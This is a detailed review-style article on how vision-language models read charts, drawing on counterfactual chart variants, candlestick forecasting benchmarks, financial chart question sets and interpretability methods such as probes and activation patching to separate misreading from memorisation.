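People wrote each ChartMuseum question while looking at a particular chart, and presumably chose one that the chart answers clearly. A chart redrawn with random data may not answer the same question as clearly. "Which year had higher sales?" is easy when the bars are at 40 and 48, and much harder if the redraw puts them at 47 and 48.

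In one published example, the model has to find the month when a line for metals prices peaked. The answer is May 2024 on the original chart and December 2024 on the variant. December has no label on the axis, so the model has to work it out from the labels for November and February. GPT-5.4 got the variant right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered November. In another example, the model has to count the steps between two points on a staircase-shaped line. The correct answer changed from 4 to 6, and GPT-5.4, which was right on the original chart, answered 10 on the variant.

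These are real failures to read a chart, but they don't show that the model answered questions about the first chart without reading it. To find out, researchers would have to test people on the variants as well, or compare variants whose answers are equally easy to see. The inspection by eye covered the reconstructions, which show the old data.

A similar dispute concerns maths problems in text. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic regenerated school-maths problems from templates, and its creators took the lower scores of 25 models as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-evaluated 20 open-weight models and argue that this conclusion rests on "shaky statistical ground".

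### Misreading or memory

A model that answers from memory should give the old answer, whatever the new chart shows. Most of the errors aren't like that. On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models gave a stale answer in 9.4% of cases and a new wrong answer in 32.7%, so more than three quarters of their errors were new. On ChartQA it was over 90%. A new wrong answer usually means that the model's answer did change with the chart and that the model misread the chart or reasoned badly from it. (It can also be a fresh guess.)

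Some stale answers are probably accidents too. If a question has five plausible answers and the model picks a wrong one at random, it gives the old answer one time in four. The observed share of wrong answers that match the old chart is 9.4 / (9.4 + 32.7) = 22%, which chance would be enough to explain for questions like that, but not for questions that ask for a number.

A random redraw sometimes leaves the right answer unchanged. A model that repeats its old answer is then scored as having updated correctly, so the stale rate is a lower limit on how often models repeat their old answers.

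Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of memory in the models' written explanations. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they took every stale answer on ChartMuseum and an equal number of new wrong answers, and compared the explanation for each answer with the one the same model had written for the original chart. GPT-4.1 mini scored how many specific claims about the original chart reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 100.

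| Model | Stale answers compared | Claim reuse, stale | Claim reuse, new wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 89.1 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 86.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 85.6 | 65.7 |

This is weak evidence for memory, because two explanations that lead to the same answer will tend to contain the same claims. If both answers are that television takes up the most years, both explanations will include the claim that the television band is the longest. A fairer comparison would use variants where the old answer is still correct. If the explanations for those variants overlap just as much, the overlap isn't evidence of memory.

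One of their examples is a chart of the ages at which people take up various activities, with a question about which "time waster" lasts longest. All three models still answered "Watching TV" after the data changed. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same explanation both times. But Claude gave television's starting age as 1–2 on the original and 3–4 on the variant, and Gemini changed it from 6 to 4. A model repeating a memorised answer would not be expected to change the ages. It seems at least as likely that the models looked at the new bands, which have irregular shapes and no marked ends, and compared them badly.

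GPT-4.1 is a useful case as well. OpenAI released it in April 2025, a month before ChartMuseum came out, so it can't have learned the benchmark's questions. It still fell from 50.7% to 39.2%. (It could have seen some of the charts themselves.)

Jiang and colleagues say that their analyses can't distinguish memorisation from randomness, harder variants, misreading or other reasoning errors. That seems right, though the numbers fit misreading somewhat better than the other explanations.

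### When the old answer is a famous fact

Memory matters much more when the new chart contradicts something widely known. *CounterCount* (2026) uses pictures of familiar subjects instead of charts and changes the number of some feature. It reports that the accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on pictures with the usual number to 49.5% on altered ones, where most of the wrong answers were the usual number.

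The same is true of Lee and colleagues' charts that contradict well-known facts. When GPT-5.5 didn't follow the chart, it gave the real-world fact three quarters of the time, whereas stale answers made up under a quarter of the proprietary models' errors on ChartMuseum. The multiple-choice format contributes to this difference, since the fact was always one of the options.

Lee and colleagues gave the same questions to 30 people without telling them that the charts were false. People picked the chart's answer 61% of the time, less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (79%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (91%). When people picked a different answer, they had mostly misread the chart and rarely chose the factually correct answer.

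When instructed to treat the chart as the truth, Qwen3-VL-32B went from mostly answering with real-world facts to mostly following the chart, so it could already read many of these charts without the instruction. The same instruction made no reliable difference to GPT-5.5.

They also ran a version of VLAT with randomised data, which is closer to what Jiang and colleagues did. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 6 points lower on it than on the ordinary VLAT. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points lower, but only 6 points lower when the prompt asked it to describe the chart first. As with the ChartMuseum drop, the cause is ambiguous, since random data can also be harder to read.

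### Editing the legend or the labels instead

New data changes many things in a chart at once. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the data the same and editing only the parts that show which mark is which.

In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) drew 900 charts and edited their legends in two ways. Some edits, such as moving the legend or reordering its entries, should leave the answer unchanged, while others, such as swapping which colour belongs to which series, should change it. Consistency is how often a model keeps the right answer after the first kind of edit, and responsiveness is how often it moves to the new right answer after the second. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77% for consistency and 80% for responsiveness, Qwen3.5-27B 65% and 58%, and GPT-4.1 mini 61% and 31%. GPT-4.1 mini's low responsiveness suggests that it often misses the swap.

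In a tighter experiment, Qwen3.5-27B had to give the rank of a series in a chart while the order of the legend was rotated and everything else, including the right answer, stayed the same. The model was right 58% of the time when the series' place in the legend matched its rank, and 30% when it didn't. In the mismatched charts, it answered with the legend position 36% of the time, more often than with the right rank. On a benchmark whose legends always follow the order of the lines, this shortcut would be scored as chart reading.

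*TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026. It used contour plots, where each line joins points of equal value, as on a hiking map. Only the innermost ring around a point A and the next ring out have printed values. If the inner ring is marked 900 and the outer one 890, the ground rises towards A, and the right answer to "Is A higher or lower than most of its surroundings?" is "higher".

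Each plot has two versions. In the first, the label closest to A is 900. In the second, the closest label is 890, and the 900 is further around its ring. Each number stays on its own ring, so the correct answer is the same in both versions. A model that matches the nearest number to the nearest ring will get the second version wrong.

| Model | Nearest label is on the inner ring | Nearest label is on the outer ring |
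|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

GPT-6 Luna scored 21%, so far below the 50% expected by chance that it must usually be following the nearest label. The plots aren't too hard for people, since two of the researchers answered correctly in 107 of 108 attempts without knowing the key.

This design avoids both problems with Chartographer's variants, because it doesn't select questions by earlier success and both versions contain the same lines and numbers. It can also separate reading a number from knowing what the number refers to. Kawakatsu and colleagues had ten open models copy out the two printed values, and looked only at the plots where a model had copied both correctly in both versions. The drop remained significant in seven of the eight models with a clear enough result to test. Mistral-Small-3.2,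 for example, still fell from 77% to 30%. These models could read the digits but attached them to the wrong line.

Zooming in on the area around A raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the harder version to 99%, but Claude Opus 5.5 still scored only 81%. Worked examples, step-by-step instructions and even a tool that returned the correct value didn't remove the drop in any open model.

Counterfactual charts are also well suited to training, because a model can't get the right answer for both versions of a chart from the words of the question alone. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes a method that changes only the parts of a chart that decide the answer and trains a model on the resulting pairs. It reports strong results with much less data than usual. It is less clear how far such gains carry over to other kinds of charts. Kawakatsu and colleagues trained two open models on 20,000 contour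 plots, and the drop on new contour plots disappeared in three of four runs, but it remained in every run on scatter plots and real terrain maps.

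## Editing single candlesticks while the trend stays the same

An edited price chart, unlike an edited bar chart, has no known right answer, because nobody knows what the price would have done next. The candles that traders look for also tend to come at the end of a rise or a fall, so a model that forecasts "up" after one of them may be responding to the candle or only to the rise before it. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by editing only the last few candles of a chart.

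### Patterns that come with a trend

Some of this overlap is a matter of definition. A hammer is a candle with a small body and a lower wick more than twice as long. *COVID-19 Forecasts via Stock Market Indicators* (2021), which searched market data for such patterns, counts a candle as a hammer only after a fall in price. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020) lists an inverted hammer, which traders call a "shooting star" when the same shape appears in a rising market.

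Wang turns the problem into a theorem. Let S be the past trend, and let Z be 1 if the chart contains the telling pattern and 0 if it doesn't. In an imaginary market, Z is 1 whenever the trend is above some threshold τ and 0 otherwise, except on a small share ε of charts, where it is the other way round. Two models forecast in this market:

- The pattern reader gives a probability p₁ of a rise if Z = 1, and a lower probability p₀ if Z = 0.
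- The trend follower gives p₁ if S > τ and p₀ otherwise, whatever the candles look like.

The two models give different answers only on the share ε of charts where pattern and trend disagree. Suppose a researcher tests one of the models on m charts and has to say which one it is. The chance that the m charts include even one on which the two would differ is at most mε. If there is no such chart, the results are identical for both models and the researcher can only guess. So whatever method the researcher uses, for at least one of the two models the chance of a wrong verdict is at least

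½ (1 − mε),

or zero if mε is above 1. With ε = 0.001 and 100 charts, mε is 0.1 and the bound is ½ × 0.9 = 0.45, hardly better than a coin toss. This holds for accuracy, calibration and any other score computed from the charts, the outcomes and the answers.

The proof is sound, but it depends on ε being tiny, and Wang gives no estimate of ε for real markets. With ε = 0.05, the chance that the two models agree on all of 100 charts is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and one disagreement is enough to tell them apart because both are deterministic. Real values of ε are probably larger, because a hammer must follow a fall but most falls don't end in a hammer. If a fifth of all charts end in a fall and one in ten of those ends in a hammer, a model that reads hammers and a model that reads falls disagree on 18% of charts.

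An average forecasting score still can't separate a model that follows trends from one that reads patterns, even if the two disagreed on 18% of the charts, because future prices are too noisy. Hu and colleagues found that most models forecast well from real charts only when a stock kept rising or kept falling. This fits a trend follower but doesn't rule out a pattern reader.

### Two charts that differ in the last candle

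Researchers can separate pattern from trend by making them disagree, using a pair of charts that are identical except for one deliberate change. VQA v2, an earlier set of questions about photographs, also pairs similar images that have different answers to the same question. *GroundBench* (2026) notes that this makes language alone insufficient.

Suppose a stock has traded between 95 and 105 for weeks, and two charts of it differ only in the last candle and its volume bar. In the first chart, the last candle closes at 108 on twice the usual volume, which traders call a breakout confirmed by volume. In the second, it closes at 104 on low volume, which makes it a failed breakout. The trend follower should give both charts the same answer, and the pattern reader should give the first a higher probability of a rise.

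Real models are noisy, so one pair isn't enough. If a pattern reader moves in the right direction on a share ½ + δ of the pairs, and a trend follower on half of them, then a test that draws the line halfway between has an error of at most

exp(−nδ²/2)

after n pairs. With δ = 0.2, this is 0.37 for 50 pairs and 0.001 for 351, the number of pairs in the main results.

Wang edits the price data and then draws the chart from the edited data. Covering a candle with a grey patch would be simpler, but a model might react to the patch. Changing the last close also changes the trend a little. If the stock stood at 100 twenty days earlier, for example, it might have risen 8% in one chart and 4% in the other. Only edits confined to the volume bar leave the trend unchanged.

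### The four test sets

The charts come from public records of stocks, funds and cryptocurrencies. Each main-setting chart covers 60 periods, and the task is to forecast the direction over the next five. The images show no ticker, company name, date or absolute price. Every price is a multiple of the first close,

P̃ = 100 × P / (first close),

so each chart starts near 100. This closes the recall route that the header in Hu and colleagues' charts left open. Colours, backgrounds, axes and moving averages vary at random.

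The outcome doesn't come from what the market really did next. The benchmark sets it by a known rule, which differs between four sets:

| Set | How the outcome arises | What a sensible model does |
|---|---|---|
| M0, no signal | Each chart counts once as "up" and once as "down", or the simulated future has no drift | Answers 50%, or declines |
| M1, edited candles | A trading rule links a pattern to the outcome, and each chart has a matched partner | Moves towards what the rule implies |
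| M2, trend swaps | The outcome agrees with the past trend, has no link to it, or goes against it | Does about equally well on all three |
| M3, market conditions | The same pattern appears in trending, sideways and volatile markets | Is less confident in volatile ones |

(The "martingale" in the title is a price series whose expected next value is its current value, so the past gives no hint of direction.)

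The prompt asks for a direction, the probability of a rise, the parts of the chart the model relied on and a short explanation, but not for written reasoning. Seven models were tested with no extra training. The results tables include their scores on M0, M1 and M2, but give M3 only for simple non-visual baselines.

### The trend coefficient and the pattern coefficient

To separate the two influences, Wang fits one regression per model to all its answers on M0 and M1:

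log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β_S · S + β_E · E + prompt effect + style effect.

Here p is the model's probability of a rise, and the left side is its log-odds. S is the past trend in standard deviations. E is +1 if the edited pattern implies a rise under the rule, −1 if it implies a fall, and 0 if there is no pattern. β_S measures how much the model follows the trend, and β_E measures how much it follows the pattern.

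The next two columns of the table below come from the other measures. The pair score is the share of matched pairs on which the answer moved in the rule's direction, with identical answers counting as half. If 90 of 100 pairs get identical answers, six move the right way and four the wrong way, the score is 0.51. The trend gap is the difference between a model's AUC on the M2 charts where the outcome agrees with the trend and on those where it goes against it. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "up" chart gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen "down" chart, so 0.5 is guessing.)

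| Model | Trend coefficient | Pattern coefficient | Pair score | Trend gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.200 | −0.077 | 0.430 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | −0.077 | 0.466 | 0.455 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.372 | −0.171 | 0.444 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o | 0.216 | −0.064 | 0.453 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.409 | 0.008 | 0.504 | 0.520 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.208 | −0.020 | 0.507 | 0.399 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.365 | 0.042 | 0.499 | 0.591 |

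All seven models' forecasts tend to follow the past trend. For Claude Sonnet, a trend one standard deviation stronger raises a 50% forecast to 59%, while a pattern that is bullish under the rule lowers the same 50% forecast to 46%. The pattern coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero for the three open models and negative for the four commercial ones.

On M0, where 50% is the only defensible answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave charts with the strongest past rises a probability 32 points higher than it gave charts with the deepest falls. The other models' gaps were between 11 and 30 points.

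The models failed in two ways. The open models gave exactly the same probability to both charts in 86 to 96% of pairs. The commercial models gave identical answers less often, in 15 to 67% of pairs, but only 36 to 46% of their changes went in the direction the rule implies.

As a control, Wang trained a vision-language model on the rules, and it scored 0.91 on the same pairs. But it had also learned to answer against the trend, with a trend gap of −0.465. A recalibrated version had almost no trend gap (−0.019) and still scored 0.83 on the pairs. So the images contain enough information for a model to learn these rules, at least with training on them, which the other seven models didn't have.

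Wang writes that "trend dominates evidence for every model". That is fair for the open models, but for the commercial ones it depends on the units, since the trend coefficient is per standard deviation and the evidence coefficient is per pattern. Swapping a bearish pattern for a bullish one moves Claude Sonnet's log-odds by 2 × 0.171 = 0.34, nearly as much as a standard deviation of trend, but in the wrong direction.

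### Following the trend takes a look at the picture

The paper treats trend-following as a shortcut, and in some ways it is one, but it still depends on the image. These charts carry no name, date or real price and come with no report or table, so a model can learn only from the image that the price has been rising. All seven models' forecasts correlated with the past trend, at 0.40 to 0.62, so they all used the image, though coarsely, like a person who glances at a chart and sees a line going up. This is quite different from a model answering 48 because it remembers Brackwell's sales.

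The models also seem to use the drawn marks. Swapping the colours, so that red candles meant rises instead of falls, moved the average forecast by at most half a point. The change would have been larger if the models had relied on colour.

Trend-following also appears when a model gets numbers instead of pictures. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the past monthly returns of S&P 500 stocks as numbers and asked for the next month's return. Its forecasts rose with each of the earlier returns. A weakness in reading candles can't fully explain trend-following, because Qwen3-32B had no candles to read. *AI Trading* (2026), which tested language models on price data and not on images, leaves open whether reading a chart gives a different signal from the numbers or "merely replicates it". For trend-following, the chart seems to give the same signal as the numbers.

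Following the trend isn't obviously a mistake, either. On M0 the future is a coin toss, but nobody told the models that. A model that has learned that real trends sometimes continue might reasonably assign a 55% chance of that, though 80% would be harder to defend.

### Seeing a candle and disagreeing with the rule

A model whose answer shifts in the opposite direction from the rule must have detected the edit. Failure to detect the pattern is therefore an unlikely explanation for the commercial models' results, at least on the pairs where they responded.

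The most common pattern in M1 is a low-volume failed breakout, in which the price rises on thin trading. Under the rule, this is a bearish sign. The pooled score on these pairs was 0.12. Because identical answers count as half, a score that low means the answers moved the wrong way on at least 76% of the pairs. The open models rarely changed their answers, so this figure must mostly reflect the commercial ones. Wang thinks the models follow the direction of the final move and miss what it means under the rule, which seems right.

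That would also explain the negative coefficients. The four commercial models average 0.45 over all pairs. If failed breakouts made up a third of the pairs and scored 0.12, the other patterns would need to average about 0.61, which would favor the rules. So the commercial models may not generally oppose the rules. They may just follow the last candle, which agrees with some rules and contradicts the failed-breakout rule. This is a guess from the arithmetic, because the paper doesn't give pair scores for the other patterns.

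A model might also detect the failed breakout but give the rule no weight. Wang doesn't claim that candlestick patterns predict prices, and defines understanding a pattern as giving a forecast that moves the way the rule implies. But the prompt asks for a forecast, so a model could read the chart correctly and still ignore the pattern because it is a poor predictor. A pattern coefficient of zero would then reflect a reasonable forecast. One way to check is to state the rule in the prompt and ask the model to apply it. The benchmark includes a "rule-card" prompt, but the published results don't show pair scores for it separately. A more direct check is to ask about the chart itself, such as whether the last candle closed above the range.

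The open models' identical answers are easier to misread because these models wrote out their probabilities, and models tend to write round numbers. A shift from 0.64 to 0.66 disappears if the model writes 0.65 both times. Measuring the probabilities of the answer tokens, as Ghosh and colleagues did with conflicting reports, would pick up such a shift. Two of these models were also very sensitive to wording. Changing the prompt moved InternVL3-8B's log-odds by up to 1.07, enough to turn 50% into 74%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by up to 0.92. Compared with effects of that size, a measured change of zero after editing one candle is not very surprising.

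The models' explanations were no better guide to what they had used. Wang edited the part of the chart that a model said it had relied on, and compared the effect with that of a similar-sized edit elsewhere. If the explanation were accurate, the first edit should have moved the forecast more. The differences were all small, ranging from −0.018 to 0.014. The −0.018 was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and is well beyond the 0.004 that the test could detect, so the unrelated edits moved that model's forecast slightly more.

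### Charts that look synthetic

A program inserted the M1 patterns, and a classifier could tell M1 charts from M0 charts by their general statistics with an AUC of 0.93. A model might therefore be reacting to traces of the insertion that make the charts look odd, rather than to the patterns themselves.

As a check, Wang reweighted the M1 pairs so that those resembling ordinary charts counted more. The pair scores barely changed. GPT-5.3's went from 0.430 to 0.405, for example, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's from 0.507 to 0.509. But the AUC on M1 fell from between 0.47 and 0.52 to between 0.31 and 0.34 for all seven models. Wang comments that "recovery remains weak".

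Calling this result "weak" understates the change. A model with an AUC of 0.5 can't tell bullish patterns from bearish ones. With an AUC of 0.31, a model given one chart of each kind rates the bearish one higher about 69% of the time, so reversing its forecasts would give a respectable AUC of 0.69. The 95% intervals all lie below 0.45, so the result is consistently in the wrong direction.

The edited candles can't be the main cause of the drop in AUC, because the open models hardly reacted to the edits and their AUCs fell just as far. The AUC compares different charts, so it is also affected by their other differences, including the trend. If the ordinary-looking charts with bullish patterns mostly came after falls, and those with bearish patterns after rises, any model that follows the trend would rank them backwards. This would also explain why the pair score, which cancels most of the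 trend, didn't change. A simple rule that extends the trend already had an AUC of 0.463 on M1 before the reweighting. Running the same rule with the new weights would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report it.

Reweighting also can't remove traces that the classifier didn't measure, as Wang acknowledges. Some of the trained control's 0.91 might likewise come from quirks in how the program edits a candle.

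### Candlestick questions with checkable answers

Questions about what the chart shows avoid the argument over rules, because their answers aren't a matter of opinion. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,200 of them in its benchmark, FinKLineBench, which came out in October. They cover 138 task types, with eight or nine questions each. At least two people labelled every question, and a financial expert settled disagreements.

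One question requires the model to find the day with the largest candle body and the day with the widest range between high and low. The answer is 19 March for the body (102.20 to 104.00, or 1.80) and 10 March for the range (100.40 to 106.00, or 5.60). A model that counts the long upper wick on 10 March as part of the body gets it wrong. Each question includes any threshold or definition the task needs, and an answer is correct only if every part is right.

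Some models answered directly from the image. Others could write and run Python code in a sandbox (a closed environment), for instance to crop the chart or measure a bar in pixels. The table shows accuracy in percent and the number of questions in each group.

| Model | Basic features (132) | Dates and panels (544) | Patterns (454) | Combinations (70) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct | 93.2 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 1.4 | 40.1 |
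| GPT-5.5, direct | 84.8 | 41.7 | 21.1 | 5.7 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct | 94.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct | 58.3 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with code | 50.8 | 20.6 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Fin-Thinker, with code | 97.7 | 51.8 | 47.8 | 14.3 | 53.2 |

The large models can usually identify which way a candle went or where the highest price is. They are much worse at matching a candle to its date or to the volume bar below it. A chart's axis shows only a few dates, so the model has to count candles. DeepEyesV2 took the five date labels on a chart to mean that it covered five trading days. It also took a green volume bar to mean that volume had risen, without comparing the heights of the bars.

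The patterns column bears most directly on the edited pairs. Its questions cover features such as gaps, long wicks and crossings of moving averages, and the ten models that answered directly got only 18 to 33% of them right. None of those ten models is among the seven in Wang's test, so the comparison is loose. Still, the low scores make simple misreading a plausible explanation when a model doesn't respond to a volume-confirmed breakout, because recognizing one requires reading the last candle and its volume bar together.

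### What running code adds

Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse with code than without, because only 10% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Zhang and colleagues then trained it to use code, partly on 32,184 worked solutions in which a program's output led to the right answer. The trained model, Fin-Thinker, ran code successfully 87% of the time and scored 53.2%. It scored 50.5% on the 61 task types that weren't in its training data and 55.3% on the others, so it hadn't just memorised the kinds of question.

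The code's share of the gain is less certain. The same base model scored 29.2% after training on the answers alone and 34.6% after training on written reasoning, with the same 32,184 questions and charts. But Fin-Thinker also had an earlier round of training on 20,480 other examples and a final round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). None of the large commercial models were allowed to use code. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8's 40.1% with Fin-Thinker's 53.2% therefore compares a model without special training or tools to one with both. Claude might have scored above 53.2% with the same sandbox.

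The paper also reports no run without the charts. Lucky guesses are rare when an answer requires a full set of dates and values, but some questions have answers like "bullish" or "bearish". Running the base model without the images would have been an easy way to check how much its 23.6% depended on them.

A right answer may rest on the wrong part of the chart, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 check whether the recorded evidence supported each correct answer. When only supported answers counted, Fin-Thinker's score fell from 53.2% to 43.1%. Qwen3.5-9B with code fell from 20.0% to 8.2%, so more than half of its right answers lacked support. GPT-5.6 had also guided the model in producing its training solutions, which might have made it a lenient judge, but it agreed with human checkers on 97% of 300 answers.

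Running code can hide a model's guess instead of testing it. In one case, DeepEyesV2 wrote its assumed dates into a program as constants, ran it and got the same assumptions back as output.

A published worked example shows a subtler failure. The question is about a screenshot from the financial site Eastmoney. Among days 8 to 29, it considers only days with a negative MACD bar (MACD is an indicator based on two moving averages), and asks which of them had the highest volume and whether that day's candle was bullish or bearish. The code goes through these steps:

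1. It locates the price, volume and MACD panels and marks the red and green pixels.
2. It finds that the MACD bars are 33 pixels apart, and so counts 36 days.
3. It measures the height of each day's volume bar in pixels.
4. It compares red and green pixels to decide whether each MACD bar is positive or negative.
5. It keeps the negative days in the interval and picks the tallest volume bar.

The answer is day 25. Its bar is 89 pixels tall, and its candle has 1,896 green pixels and 48 red ones, so it is "bearish". Day 14 has a taller bar, but its MACD bar is positive.

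The third step went wrong, though. Volume bars stand on the bottom edge of their panel, and day 25's measurement reaches that edge. For day 27, which also had a negative MACD bar, the code recorded something 5 pixels thick and about 90 pixels above the edge, which is probably a line drawn across the panel. The same thing happened on 11 of the 22 days in the interval. The recorded measurements therefore can't rule out that day 27 had more volume than day 25, even though the program ran without errors.

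## Looking inside the model for use of the image

GPT-5.5 got only 21% of the candlestick pattern questions right, and its wrong answers don't reveal where the reading broke down. The same problem arises with a single bar. Suppose the Brackwell chart has no printed values, the 2023 bar stands at 48, and a model answers 40. The mistake could have happened at three points:

1. The image encoder's vectors may not record the bar's height, so the language model never receives it.
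2. The vectors may carry the height, but the language model fails to get it out. Researchers call this an extraction failure.
3. The language model may get the height out, but something else, such as a remembered figure, outweighs it.

Removing or redrawing the chart can't always distinguish these causes, because each can produce the same wrong answer. Researchers therefore also examine the vectors inside the model.

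### Maps, probes and patches

A *relevance map* colours the parts of an image that carried weight in the model's calculation. The simplest kind displays the weights from the self-attention layers. Dong and Crisan adapted a method that multiplies each weight by a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in that weight would change the score of the model's answer. For one word of the question and one image patch j, the relevance is

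R_j = Σ A_j · max(0, ∂y/∂A_j),

where A_j is the attention weight between them and y is the answer's score. The sum runs over the chosen layers and over the parallel sets of attention weights in each. If one patch has a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.1, and another has 0.1 and 0.6, their relevances are 0.04 and 0.06. The patch with less attention counts for more.

A *linear probe* is a small formula that a researcher fits to the model's internal vectors. To test whether a vector h carries the height of Brackwell's bar, the researcher collects vectors from many charts with known heights and finds weights w and b that bring w·h + b close to the height. If the formula also predicts the heights in new charts, the vector carries the height.

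In *activation patching*, the researcher asks the model the same question about two charts, one with a bar at 48 and the other with that bar at 33. The researcher then copies some vectors from the second run into the first and lets the first run finish. If the answer changes from 48 to 33, the copied vectors carried information that the answer depends on.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
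|---|---|---|
| Relevance map | Which patches had weight in the calculation | Whether changing those patches would change the answer |
| Linear probe | The information is present in the vectors | Whether the model uses it |
| Activation patching | The copied vectors affect the answer | What the model does with them afterwards |

A failed probe is weak evidence too. The information may be present in a form that a simple weighted sum can't pick up.

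### What the encoder keeps and what the language model gets out

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, tried to separate the first two kinds of failure. They first tested the encoder without a language model. CLIP, a widely used encoder, is trained to match images with captions, so researchers can test it by giving it a chart and several captions and checking which caption it places closest to the chart. In one example, the right caption gives the share of children in Malawi who were anaemic in 1991 as 76.3%, and a wrong one gives 40.6%. On average, CLIP picked the right caption 25.5% of the time, compared with 21.3% for guessing.

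This result alone makes the encoder seem to capture almost nothing from charts. Liu and colleagues then attached the same encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters and trained the combination on 250,000 chart examples without changing the encoder. They also tried a better encoder, made by training CLIP further on about 8 million captions, with deliberately wrong captions for contrast. The table gives accuracy in percent.

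| Encoder and training | Average of ten scores | FigureQA (yes/no) | PlotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, general training only | 25.9 | 51.2 | 12.6 |
| Original encoder, plus chart training | 53.2 | 78.4 | 41.7 |
| Improved encoder, plus chart training | 56.0 | 86.2 | 44.8 |

Chart training raised accuracy on FigureQA from chance to 78% with the same encoder, so the encoder's vectors must have held much more information than the caption test suggested. The training could also have taught the model which answers are common. To test this, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with a randomly weighted encoder, and it failed to converge. Learning the common answers is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on its own.

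Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoder "remains a critical bottleneck", but their results suggest that extraction is the larger problem. Chart training added 27 points to the average, while the better encoder added about 3, or about 5 with a smaller language model. They tested only one encoder, so the balance could be different in models with newer ones.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, used scatter plots to look for where models fail in reading charts. They drew 768 plots with 1 to 16 points on a small grid, each point with its own combination of shape and colour, such as a red square. They asked 3,968 questions about the number of points, their positions, the distances between them, the extremes and the means. InternVL3 got 69.3% right, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and Llama 3.2 55%.

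Several results point to extraction as the main problem:

- Probes recovered the points' coordinates from the encoder's vectors with 100% accuracy on new plots, so the coordinates were there even when the model gave a wrong answer.
- Probes did worse on the vectors inside the language models. In LLaVA-OneVision, their accuracy dropped sharply and didn't recover.
- When Tartaglini and colleagues asked for a list of all the coordinates, Llama 3.2 fell from 91% accuracy on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision never got above 60%.
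- Both of these models answered many more questions correctly when they received the true coordinates as text.

Each of these results is fairly weak evidence alone, but together they make a good case that these two models lose the coordinates between the encoder and the language model. InternVL3, by contrast, listed coordinates almost perfectly, even on crowded plots, but like the other two models it scored 0% at counting 16 points.

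A second set of plots had 16 to 128 points, with questions about correlations, clusters, outliers and the shape of a trend. Giving the models the true coordinates consistently made their answers worse. So extracting every point isn't the only way to read a chart, and it may be a bad way to answer questions about an overall pattern. The grid plots are much coarser than a real chart. A probe that can tell eight positions apart doesn't show that an encoder preserves the difference between a candle that closes at 104 and one that closes at 105.

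Tartaglini and colleagues also patched the encoder. They took pairs of plots and swapped only the vectors of the patches that contained the points. At the encoder's first layer, this always changed the answer to the other plot's answer, as expected, because swapping those vectors there amounts to swapping the picture. In deeper layers it changed the answer less often, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swaping either the points or everything else, because information about a point had spread to other positions. This spread is a problem for relevance maps, which assign each vector's weight to the patch where the vector started.

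### The right bar and the wrong answer

Dong and Crisan applied their maps to four open models answering questions about charts from Mini-VLAT, a 12-question version of VLAT. One question asked for Japan's internet speed from a bar chart of speeds by country. All four models gave weight to the printed word "Japan", but only ChartGemma, a small model trained on chart questions, also gave clear weight to Japan's bar. It was also the only model to answer correctly. LLaVA-1.5's answer seemed to come from its training rather than the chart.

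The maps also highlighted the right place when the answer was wrong. For a question about the city with the most metro stations, ChartGemma put the most weight on Shanghai's bubble, the correct one, but answered Beijing. For the price of peanuts in Seoul, it picked out the right segment of a stacked bar but gave the wrong price. These look like extraction failures, though the maps can't show what information the model took from the places they highlight.

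Dong and Crisan argue that the maps also protect against memorised tests, because a model that answers from memory would not focus on the right part of the chart. A map could reveal memorisation that way, but it can't rule it out, since a model may put weight on Japan's bar because the question names Japan and still give a remembered number.

Researchers also have to choose which maps to examine, because each layer and each word of the question produces a different one. Dong and Crisan picked representative maps to compare with sketches that people had made while answering, and they call interpretation "more of an art than a science". Small changes in wording also affected the maps. ChartGemma's map for "decreasing" covered the downward stretch of a line, but its map for "falling" did not.

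### A blue banana

The evidence for the third kind of failure, in which a model overrides what it has extracted from the image, comes from pictures of objects. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open models on 493 pictures of things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and 727 pictures with the usual sizes reversed. A model that calls the banana yellow either missed the blue or detected it and still answered with the usual colour.

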